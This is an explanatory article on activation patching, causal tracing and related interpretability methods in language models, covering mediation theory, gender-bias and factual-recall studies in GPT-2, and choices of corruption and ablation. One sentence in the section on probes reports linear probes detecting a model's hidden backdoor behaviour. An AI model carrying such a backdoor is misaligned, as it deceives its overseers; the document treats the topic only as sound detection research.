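# Activation patching, causal tracing and attribution patching in language models

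## What patching measures: model parts, the three runs and mediated effects

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The experimenter runs a language model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, and its logic comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. Causal tracing, an early form of activation patching, corrupts a prompt with random noise and then restores parts of the original computation. Researchers used it to find where factual recall happens in a model. Attribution patching, a related method, replaces most of the experiments with a calculation that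 estimates the effect of every patch at once.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then adds further vectors to it. GPT-2, the OpenAI model family used in much of the patching literature, has 12 layers in its smallest standard version and 48 in its largest. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own.

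One can picture the model as a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer, and one residual-stream state in every cell. Two kinds of part connect the cells. An attention head moves information between positions: it assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from their states, and adds the result to the current state. The heads of one layer work in parallel and their outputs simply add up. An MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on one position at a time. It expands the state into a longer list of numbers, the neurons, passes each through a nonlinear function, and adds a combination of the results back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update in a form equivalent to this one, which leaves out a rescaling step:

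h′(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + Σ head outputs(ℓ, t)

h(ℓ, t) = h′(ℓ, t) + MLP(h′(ℓ, t))

Here h(ℓ, t) is the state after layer ℓ at position t. An activation is any vector that a part of the model computes at one position in a prompt, and a component is any part whose activation an experimenter can replace, such as a residual-stream state, a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace one term without directly changing the others. Later terms will still change, since each head and MLP layer is a nonlinear function of the state it receives.

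At the last position, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A gradient lists how fast a chosen output number changes as each number inside the model changes slightly.

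### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the experimenter records the output.
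3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by the stored value from the clean run.

The model then recomputes everything downstream of the overwritten activation, while all other activations keep their Colosseum values. A common output measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patch has raised the logit difference by 4, and the gap between the corrupted and clean runs is 8. Zhang and Nanda divide the change by the gap, which gives 0.5 here, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Repeating the patched run for each of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 produces a map of the heads that matter for this pair of prompts.

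Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is called denoising, and copying a corrupted activation into the clean run is called noising. Both measure only the effects of differences between the prompts. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts are both English sentences about the location of a landmark, so a component that detects the language, or that a place name should come next, will have much the same activation in both runs. Patching that component will change the output little, even if the model depends on it heavily.

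### Why a probe is not enough

Before interventions became common, researchers usually studied a model's internals with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the property can be decoded from that layer. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) objected that such methods can measure only whether the information exists, "not whether it is actually used by the model".

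A probe can be accurate without showing what the model uses, for several reasons. The activation may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may rely on a correlate of the property being tested, such as word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe can also reach high accuracy on noise. Patching avoids the first problem because it measures a change in the model's own output. If swapping the activation changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", then something in that activation affects the answer.

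Probes are still useful for detection, which only requires that the information be present. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which simple linear probes detected a model's hidden backdoor behaviour, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of how well a detector separates two classes. Probing and patching can also be combined by patching only the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

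Researchers moved gradually from probes to interventions. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) find the first signs of this shift in 2017 and 2018, when researchers forced individual neurons on or off, or used a probe's gradients to alter a network's activations. These experiments lacked a common quantity to report for each component. Vig and colleagues took such a quantity from the theory of causal mediation.

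### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) considers a drug whose side effects include headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease, or strengthen or weaken the drug. How much of the drug's effect passes through the aspirin?

The direct effect is the change caused by giving the drug while holding aspirin intake at the level it would have had without the drug. The indirect effect is harder to define because no variable can be held fixed to shut off the drug's direct action. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment, so that any change must come through the aspirin.

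Let X be the cause, which changes from a reference value x₀ to a new value x₁. Let Z(x) be the value the mediator takes when X = x, and let Y(x, z) be the outcome when X = x and the mediator is set to z. For a single case, the three effects are:

Total effect: TE(x₀→x₁) = Y(x₁, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀))

Natural direct effect: NDE(x₀→x₁) = Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀))

Natural indirect effect: NIE(x₀→x₁) = Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀))

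For a population, these effects are averaged over individuals. "Natural" means that the mediator takes the value it would have had by itself under one of the two conditions, rather than a value the experimenter sets. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) traces these quantities to Robins and Greenland, who called them "pure" effects in 1992, before the term "natural" was used.

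In medicine, the term Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) is hard to estimate because nobody can find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment without treating that patient. Pearl spends much of his paper on the assumptions that make it possible to estimate the effects anyway. This problem doesn't arise with a language model, because researchers can run it on the same prompt any number of times, under any intervention, with nothing carried over from the last run.

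In patching, X is the prompt, where x₀ is the corrupted version and x₁ is the clean one. Z is the activation of the chosen component, and Y is the logit difference. Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) is then the logit difference in the patched run, and the denoising effect of a component is its natural indirect effect.

Noising measures the indirect effect of the reverse change, from x₁ back to x₀:

NIE(x₁→x₀) = Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) − Y(x₁, Z(x₁))

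Subtract this from the direct effect of the forward change. The term Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) occurs in both and cancels, and what remains is the total effect:

TE(x₀→x₁) = NDE(x₀→x₁) − NIE(x₁→x₀)

This identity, which Pearl proves as a theorem, holds for any model, however nonlinear. But the indirect effect in it belongs to the opposite direction. The more familiar sum, total equals direct plus indirect, needs the two indirect effects to be equal in size and opposite in sign. The amount by which they miss is

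−NIE(x₁→x₀) − NIE(x₀→x₁) = [Y(x₁, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₁, Z(x₀))] − [Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀))]

The first bracket is what the clean activation contributes when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt, and the second is what it contributes when the rest processes the corrupted prompt. The two are always equal in a linear model, but they can differ in a transformer because the effect of one signal on a later layer can depend on which other signals arrive with it.

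The two directions can give very different results, as one of Pearl's examples shows. A patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin. Aspirin alone cures nothing. If recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, the total effect of treatment is 1. The direct effect is 0 because the drug fails without aspirin, and the forward indirect effect is 0 because aspirin fails without the drug. Aspirin's role appears only in the reverse experiment, which takes aspirin away from a treated patient and gives an effect of −1. The total effect equals the direct effect minus this reverse indirect effect, or 1 = 0 − (−1). Similarly, if a head's output matters only in combination with a second signal, noising the head destroys the answer, but denoising it alone restores nothing.

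Redundancy produces the opposite pattern. If either of two heads suffices for the answer, denoising one head fully restores the answer, and noising only one does no damage. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare the first pattern to an AND gate and this one to an OR gate. A zero effect in one direction therefore does not show that a component plays no part.

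Some papers define the indirect effect so that direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) sets it to Y(x₁, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₁, Z(x₀)), which in patching terms is the loss from noising. Because the name can refer to either of the two experiments, anyone who compares "indirect effects" across papers has to check which prompt stayed in place. Signs also vary. Zhang and Nanda subtract the corrupted output from the patched one, whereas Barez and colleagues subtract the patched output from the unpatched one.

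### Gender bias in GPT-2

The first application of mediation analysis to language models concerned gender bias. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) extends their conference paper and covers all three effects in full. In their example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "The nurse said that" with "he" about 3.1% of the time and "she" about 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is 13.1. They measure effects as proportional changes in this ratio because the ratio varies greatly between prompts. The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The same replacement changes the logit difference by about 4.5.

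To measure indirect effects, they kept the "nurse" prompt and gave one component its value from the "man" prompt, which is the activation patching described above. The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, and intervened at the position of the profession word. The head experiments used longer sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and replaced a head's attention weights rather than its output. A GPT-2 with random weights served as a control. Its average total effect on the profession prompts was 0.12, compared with 112 for the trained model of the same size, so the bias comes from training, not the architecture.

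They found, first, that the effects were sparse. In the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on ten heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six heads that a greedy search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. About 4% of the neurons matched the effect of all of them. Neither group is a complete mechanism. Many heads reduced the effect, so a small group can match the full effect partly because the other heads cancel one another. Also, 57% of the selected neurons came from the word embeddings and the first layer, where replacing the activations of "nurse" with those of "man" is similar to editing the prompt.

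Second, Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons act in synergy, compounding one another's effects, while heads work mostly independently. In the same model, the neurons' separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, but patching all neurons together gave an effect of 112.3. In the largest GPT-2, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. For heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%.

The contrast is less clear than it looks, because effects on a proportional measure compound even when components do not interact. Ten independent components that each added 0.45 to the logit difference would score about 0.57 each, or 5.7 in sum, but about 89 together. Compounding mattered little for the head experiments in the small model, where the total effect was only 0.25. The neuron effects do not add up on this ratio, but that does not by itself show that the neurons interact.

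Third, the total effect came close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects when the mediators were heads. By the identity above, this requires the two directions of patching to agree, and Vig and colleagues tested this agreement for every head on every example in one dataset. A straight-line fit of one direction against the other had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The directions therefore matched almost exactly on average, but the fit left about a fifth of the variance unexplained, and the two results could differ for a single head on a single prompt. A nonlinear system would also be expected to look linear when effects are small. For all neurons together, the sum holds trivially because patching every neuron reproduces the "man" run and leaves no direct effect.

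Attention heads showed the same pattern in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. BERT-type models, which fill in blanks, showed it only in part, and the results depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

### One experiment under several names

Several groups arrived at the same operation for different purposes, and their terms still overlap. Geiger and colleagues introduced the interchange intervention in 2020 to test whether a network follows a hypothesised algorithm. The test swaps the activation that is supposed to hold some variable and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the interchange intervention as the model's output for a "base" input, with chosen internal variables set to the values they would have on a "source" input.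 *Causal Abstraction* (2023) generalises it to variables spread across many neurons. Neither input has to be the clean one, so the term covers both noising and denoising.

"Resample ablation" usually means noising. The name distinguishes it from older ablations, which replace an activation with zeros or its average over a dataset. Those methods remove all the information the component carries, not just what differs between two prompts.

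| Name | Value inserted | Run that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Activation from the clean run | Corrupted prompt |
| Noising, resample ablation | Activation from the corrupted run | Clean prompt |
| Interchange intervention | Activation from the source run | Base prompt, clean or corrupted |
| Zero or mean ablation | Zeros, or a dataset average | Clean prompt |
| Causal tracing | Activation from the clean run | Clean prompt with noise added to the subject's embeddings |

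"Causal tracing" is the most ambiguous of these terms. Meng and colleagues coined it in 2022 for the procedure in the last row, which needs no second prompt, but other authors have since used it for denoising in general and even for all activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using the name. The original procedure is still a distinct experiment, because its corrupted run starts from embeddings that correspond to no actual text.

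## Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Causal tracing began as a search for where a language model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. In their main example, the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is being in the downtown of a city, and the object is Seattle. They gave GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and looked for the internal states that lead from the landmark's name to "Seattle".

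### The three runs and the map

GPT-2 XL breaks the prompt into seven tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown". The first four form the subject. Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, reproduced the example with a public software library and measured a probability of 97.6% for "Seattle" in the clean run.

The corrupted run uses the same prompt, but the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens. Each coordinate gets an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's embedding values, which comes to about 0.13 in GPT-2 XL. The noise has nine times the variance of the embeddings, so little of the name survives. In Arora's run the probability of "Seattle" fell to 2.6%. The most likely continuations were "Los" and "San", followed by "Seattle", "Toronto" and "Chicago",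 none of them above 3.3%. The model still predicted a city, because no noise was added to "is in downtown", but it no longer favored the right one. A trace therefore follows the subject's identity and not the relation.

In the restored run, the model again starts from the noisy embeddings, but the experimenter overwrites one residual-stream state, h(ℓ, t), with its value from the clean run. Let P(o) be the probability of the correct object in the clean run and P\*(o) its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the chosen state are

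TE = P(o) − P\*(o)

IE(ℓ, t) = P\*(o; clean h(ℓ, t)) − P\*(o)

For the Space Needle in Arora's run, the total effect (TE) is 0.976 − 0.026 = 0.950. The indirect effect is Pearl's natural indirect effect in the denoising direction, with a noised subject as the reference value and a probability as the outcome. Meng and colleagues do not divide it by the TE, so it is a difference in percentage points.

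Each restored run tests one state, so covering 48 layers and seven positions takes 336 runs and yields a heat map with one indirect effect per cell. Every run should use the same noise, as in Arora's code, or the comparisons will also reflect differences between noise samples. The top-layer cells have known values, which makes them useful for checking an implementation. The model computes its output only from the top-layer state at "downtown", so restoring that state must recover the entire total effect, and restoring the top-layer state at any other position must recover nothing. The code that Meng and colleagues released, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, includes a notebook that can run the trace on any statement.

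### Averaging over 1,000 facts

A single map may reflect a quirk of one prompt, so Meng and colleagues averaged results across 1,000 facts. An earlier version of their paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (2022), describes how they chose the sample. They let GPT-2 XL continue prompts built from a collection of facts, and kept the cases in which it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. If the model got a fact wrong, there would be no correct answer to restore. They ran every prompt with ten draws of noise. Because prompts differ in length, they grouped token positions by role, such as the last token of the subject or the last token of the prompt, before averaging.

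The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and about 8.5% in the corrupted runs, and the average total effect was 18.6%. The Space Needle's clean probability of 97.6% is therefore unusually high. Facts with high clean probabilities also influence the averages more, because a fact that starts at 10% cannot lose more than ten points.

Meng and colleagues also tried other kinds of corruption. Noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings and noise from a uniform distribution both gave smaller total effects, though still large enough to trace. In another variant, they also added noise to the token after the subject, to test whether the last subject token stood out only because it was the last token corrupted. It still stood out, with somewhat weaker effects. Replacing the subject with another real one, as Zhang and Nanda later did, gave a much weaker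 peak.

### The early site and the late site

The average map has two regions with large indirect effects, which Meng and colleagues call the early site and the late site. The early site is in the middle layers at the last subject token, and the late site is in the last layers at the last token of the prompt.

| What they restored | Where | Average indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
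| One residual-stream state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7% | 47% |
| Ten adjacent MLP outputs | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6% | 35% |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | Last subject token, highest value | 1.6% | 9% |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | Last prompt token, centred on layer 32 | about 8% | 43% |

The architecture guarantees the late site. The answer has to reach the last position before the model can output it, and the state there contains more of the finished answer in layers closer to the output. At the top layer, that state's indirect effect equals the total effect for any model and prompt.

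At the early site, restoring one vector at the last subject token, about a third of the way up the network, recovers nearly half of the average total effect while the other subject tokens remain noisy. The token "le" by itself carries almost no information about a tower in Seattle, so attention in lower layers must already have brought the rest of the name into that vector. The model could have gathered the pieces of the name at the last position instead, since that position can attend directly to "Space", "Need" and "le".

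In an example from the earlier version of the paper, Meng and colleagues used two real subjects instead of noise. They copied single vectors from a sentence about the soccer player Megan Rapinoe into one about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. This could flip the predicted sport from basketball to soccer, and the flips occurred at the same two sites. A vector at the early site therefore carries specific content about the subject, and restoring it does more than repair the damage done by noise.

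The effects of different cells are not additive. The state at layer 16 is the state at layer 15 plus what layer 16 adds, so the two cells mostly measure the same information. The map shows where clean information is enough to shift the answer. A column of strong cells can be a single signal carried from layer to layer.

Some prompts also differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters it was "Mitsubishi", with "Electric" contributing little. When the prompt asked where Madame de Montesson died, the word "Madame" mattered most. A French title could make a French city more likely without any knowledge of the person, and a trace cannot distinguish this kind of guess from recall, since both raise the probability of the correct word. In a low-confidence case about a musician's instrument, no part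 of the name was decisive, and the prediction of "piano" seemed to be a guess based on the word "performing".

Meng and colleagues found the same two sites in GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters, 44 layers). In both models, attention in the first few layers at the last subject token had a more visible effect than in GPT-2 XL. They suggest this is because a shallower network has to gather the subject's name within a layer or two.

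### Restoring windows of layers

A residual-stream state accumulates the outputs of both MLP and attention layers, so restoring it cannot show which kind of layer produced the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output generally had a negligible effect. They took this as a sign that the decisive information accumulates over several layers, so they restored ten outputs at a time instead. A window centred on layer ℓ covers the outputs of layers ℓ−4 to ℓ+5 at one position, with fewer layers near the ends of the network.

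Restoring outputs over a window of ten layers revealed a clear difference at the last subject token, with an effect of 6.6% for MLP outputs and 1.6% for attention outputs. Both windows have the same width and position, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Comparing the 6.6% with the 8.7% for a residual-stream state is less informative, because restoring the state replaces the whole sum, while restoring the MLP window replaces only what ten layers add and leaves the noisy embedding and all other additions in place.

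A window's effect is the combined effect of all its layers. The peak window, centred on layer 17, runs from layer 13 to layer 22, about a fifth of the network. Its effect alone doesn't show whether all ten layers contribute equally, whether only three contribute, or whether some layers work only in combination. But the negligible single-layer results make it unlikely that layer 17, or any other layer, usually produces the effect by itself. Neighbouring windows also share nine of their ten layers, so the effect changes gradually from one to the next even if the underlying boundary is sharp.

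Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of layers together can also produce a higher peak effect than summing the effects of restoring each layer alone. They suggest two reasons. The layers in a window may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. Or the restored outputs may keep corrupted information from spreading within the window. When only one MLP output is clean, the next layer still computes its output from a mostly noisy state and adds more noise to the residual stream.

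The best window also varies between facts. Picking the most effective MLP window for each fact raises the average probability of the correct object to 23.6%, close to the 27.0% of the clean runs. With one fixed window and position for all facts, it reaches only 15.0%. Some of this difference comes from selection, since the largest of several hundred noisy measurements will be high by chance. The rest reflects real variation, including cases like "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token is elsewhere in the name.

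### Severing the MLP layers

Restoring MLP outputs shows that they can bring back the answer when an experimenter supplies clean ones. It leaves open whether a clean state at the early site works *through* the MLP layers above it. Meng and colleagues tested this by changing the model's computation graph, the network of dependencies between its activations:

1. They ran the corrupted prompt and recorded the output of every MLP layer at the last subject token.
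2. They restored one clean state at that token, as in the ordinary trace, but held all MLP outputs there at the recorded values, so that the MLP layers could not respond to the restored state.
3. They measured the indirect effect again and compared it with the ordinary one, layer by layer.

Suppose the restored state is at layer ℓ. At a higher layer k, the state at the same position is then

h(k, t) = clean h(ℓ, t) + Σ attention outputs + Σ corrupted MLP outputs

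where both sums run over layers ℓ+1 to k. The attention layers can still respond to the clean state, and later positions can still read from it. The remaining indirect effect travels only along paths that avoid the MLP layers at this position. Freezing has no effect on the corrupted run itself, which already contains these MLP outputs, so both versions of the trace start from the same baseline.

Severing the MLPs removed the causal effect of states in the lowest layers but made little difference to the effect of states in higher layers. Severing attention at the same token instead produced no such transition. Meng and colleagues infer that the low states are inputs to a computation in the middle MLP layers and that the high states contain its output. In the example, a low state at "le" would encode the name "Space Needle" but nothing yet that helps with the question, while a higher state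 would already encode something about the tower's location.

Some of this pattern follows from the test's design. A state at layer 5 has 42 MLP layers above it that the test can freeze, while a state at layer 45 has only two, so the gap between the ordinary and the severed trace must close by the top of the network. The informative result is that it closes around the middle. The frozen outputs are also responses to a noisy state, and adding them to a clean one may actively push the answer away from "Seattle". The loss at low layers could therefore reflect both a missing computation and interference.

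The attention version of the test partly answers this objection, because it also inserts outputs from the corrupted run and causes no similar loss. But freezing attention discards less clean information. An MLP layer reads only its own position, which the experimenter has just restored. An attention head at "le" also reads from "Space" and "Need", which remain noisy whether or not the head is frozen. Even a head that does essential work in the clean run would have little clean information to read. The result rules out an important role for attention in processing the restored state, but not in assembling the name beforehand.

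Both roles are visible in GPT-J. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, traced 501 facts and found that restoring attention outputs in the earliest layers at the last subject token had a strong effect. Severing attention did not change the curve of indirect effects, but severing the MLPs opened a large gap that shrank after layer 8, so they chose layers 3 to 8 as the range that mediates recall. Researchers still use this method to choose layers. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, repeated the trace on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model, with the same ten-layer windows and severed variants. They picked layers 3 to 10, where the results of severing MLPs and severing attention differed most.

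### The localised-fact hypothesis

From these results Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism. Each MLP layer in the middle of the network takes in a vector that encodes a subject and puts out a vector that encodes remembered properties of it. These outputs accumulate in the residual stream at the subject's last token, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt. The hypothesis locates factual recall along three dimensions:

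- **In the MLP modules.** MLP outputs had about four times the effect of attention outputs at the early site, and low states lost their effect without the MLPs. Meng and colleagues also cite earlier work by Geva and colleagues, who had described MLP layers as memories that match a key and return a value.
- **In the middle layers.** The MLP windows had their strongest effect there, and the severed trace rejoined the ordinary one there.
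- **At the last token of the subject.** The early site lay at this position in the average over 1,000 facts, and it stayed there when the noise extended beyond the subject.

The evidence for the copying step is the strong effect of attention at the late site. The step is also consistent with Elhage and colleagues' earlier description of attention heads as moving information.

Attention never reaches later positions, so when the model processes "le" it has no access to "is in downtown". The middle MLP layers at that token therefore cannot retrieve the location in response to those words. If they recall anything, it must be a range of properties, perhaps that the Space Needle is a tower and that it stands in Seattle, and later processing selects from these. Causal tracing reveals little about this selection because it never corrupts the relation.

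Meng and colleagues further conjectured that no middle layer has a special role and that any of them could store any fact equally well, citing a finding by Zhao and colleagues that transformer layers can be swapped with little change in behaviour. The traces do not establish this. Restoring ten layers at a time cannot show that the layers are interchangeable, and the weak effect of restoring a single layer is equally consistent with a fact being spread over many layers. In the GPT-J study, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues accordingly treated a range of layers as jointly responsible, each adding part of the memory.

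Tracing measures which activations influence an answer while the model runs. The hypothesis also concerns storage, and therefore the weights that produce those activations, but the weights are the same in all three runs. Meng and colleagues therefore used a different intervention, ROME, which rewrites the weights of a single MLP layer to change one fact.

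## Choosing the corrupted prompt, the direction and the output measure

Meng and colleagues traced how a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise, restored clean activations in the corrupted run, and measured the probability of "Seattle". Changing any of these three choices can change which components look important. Zhang and Nanda tested the corruption method and the output measure by repeating experiments with different settings. They always patched clean activations into a corrupted run, so the evidence on direction comes from other work.

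### Gaussian noise or another prompt

Gaussian noise needs no second prompt, so an experimenter can apply it to any sentence automatically. Token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones, requires a second prompt with the same number of tokens and a different answer. Its advantage is that both prompts resemble the text the model was trained on.

To compare noise with token replacement, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts from the datasets of Meng and colleagues. One pair concerns the sports of Honus Wagner (baseball) and Don Shula (football). They used each prompt in turn as the clean and the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0%. They then restored the outputs of a window of five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, close to the peak Meng and colleagues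 had found. With token replacement, the peak was weaker, whether the measure was probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

Some of this gap is expected, because Wagner and Shula are both American sportsmen, and replacing one with the other leaves that shared information in place. Noise destroys it, so the restored layers have more to repair. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory or inflated. They also found the opposite pattern when GPT-J solved addition and subtraction problems, where token replacement gave the sharper concentration, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

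The attention heads detected also depend on the corruption method. Zhang and Nanda tested this on indirect-object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had identified the heads responsible in 2022, so the results could be compared with theirs. Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", either by adding noise to its embedding or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They patched each of the 144 heads on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the measure, both methods detected heads 5.5, 7.9 and 8.6 as helpful (7.9 means head 9 in layer 7, counting from zero). Replacement also detected 8.10 and 9.9, while noise detected 3.0 instead.

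According to Wang and colleagues, head 0.10 helps the model by attending from the second "John" to the first and signaling the repetition. But with noise as the corruption and probability as the output measure, the head wrongly appeared harmful. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, perhaps because a head in the lowest layer reads the noisy embedding directly.

Zhang and Nanda then examined the name movers, heads that attend from the last token to a name and copy it into the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the names swapped, while noise left the heads dividing their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Zhang and Nanda next restored the clean activations of a group of earlier heads that normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name. This recovered the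 whole logit difference under token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half under noise (0.49).

The divided attention is weak evidence of damage, because missing information about which name occurs twice would have the same effect. The failed repair is stronger evidence, because the steering heads supply that information and restoring them still did not return the name movers to their normal pattern. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and so breaks mechanisms as well as removing information.

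Results on a third task support the same conclusion. The model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. With logit difference as the measure, token replacement detected five heads, four of which earlier studies had found by more elaborate methods. Noise detected eight heads, including only three of those five.

Noise can also be too weak. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with noise only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the correct completion. A patch then has no lost performance to restore, so anyone who uses noise should check the corrupted run before patching.

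### What the replacement changes

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts, so the main risk with token replacement is losing track of those differences. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with variants of "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table gives the three names in order of appearance.

| Change | Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
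|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | John, Mary, John | |
| New names, same structure | Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| Repeat the other name | John, Mary, Mary | The indirect object's name and its position |
| Exchange the names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The indirect object's name, but not its position |
| Remove the repetition | John, Mary, Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |
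| Three new names | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the components involved |

In "Mary, John, Mary", the indirect object is still the second name in the sentence. A component that records only that position has the same activation in both runs, so patching it has no effect. In "John, Mary, Mary", the indirect object is the first name, so the component's activation differs between runs and patching it can change the output.

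The heads that patching detects depend heavily on which tokens are replaced. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", they detected only one of the three name movers, along with several heads that help to identify the repeated name. When they kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, they detected all three name movers but none of those other heads. Either set of results alone would leave out part of the mechanism.

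Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found a similar shift when they noised heads on this task. Head 5.5 ranked second among all 144 heads when the corrupted prompt had three new names, but was outside the top 26 when the two names were swapped. The head belongs to a group that helps detect a repeated name, and the swap leaves a repeated name in both prompts.

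Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploration, since these show what each component tracks. When the goal is to confirm a proposed circuit, the prompts should differ in everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Otherwise, an experimenter can patch a component that the circuit needs and see no effect, because its activation was the same in both prompts.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

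Ablation is useful when the question concerns a component's whole contribution. The difficulty is deciding what to insert in its place.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. If a head adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, and later layers depend on that vector, zeroing the head harms performance even if the head carries no information about the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a result, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation.

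Mean ablation preserves any constant part of a component's output, but the mean may not resemble any single activation. For example, if a head outputs one of two opposite vectors depending on the prompt, its mean output is close to zero.

Resample ablation avoids this by inserting an activation from another real prompt. This is the same as noising when the other prompt is a matched corrupted prompt. If the prompt is drawn at random, the activation can add misleading information, such as a different name, which mean ablation would average out. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares the methods on circuits optimised separately for each, using a loss that measures how far the circuit alone falls short of the full model. "Optimal" ablation inserts a constant chosen to minimise this loss.

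| Inserted activation | Loss, indirect-object task | Loss, later-year task |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.264 | 0.033 |
| From a randomly drawn prompt | 1.779 | 0.056 |
| From a matched prompt | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Optimal constant | 0.176 | 0.029 |

Random resampling gave the highest loss on both tasks, by a wide margin on the first. The ablation method also affects how well a fixed circuit scores. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that the published indirect-object circuit reproduces the model's behaviour less well under resample ablation than under mean ablation. A score for a set of components is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation method was used.

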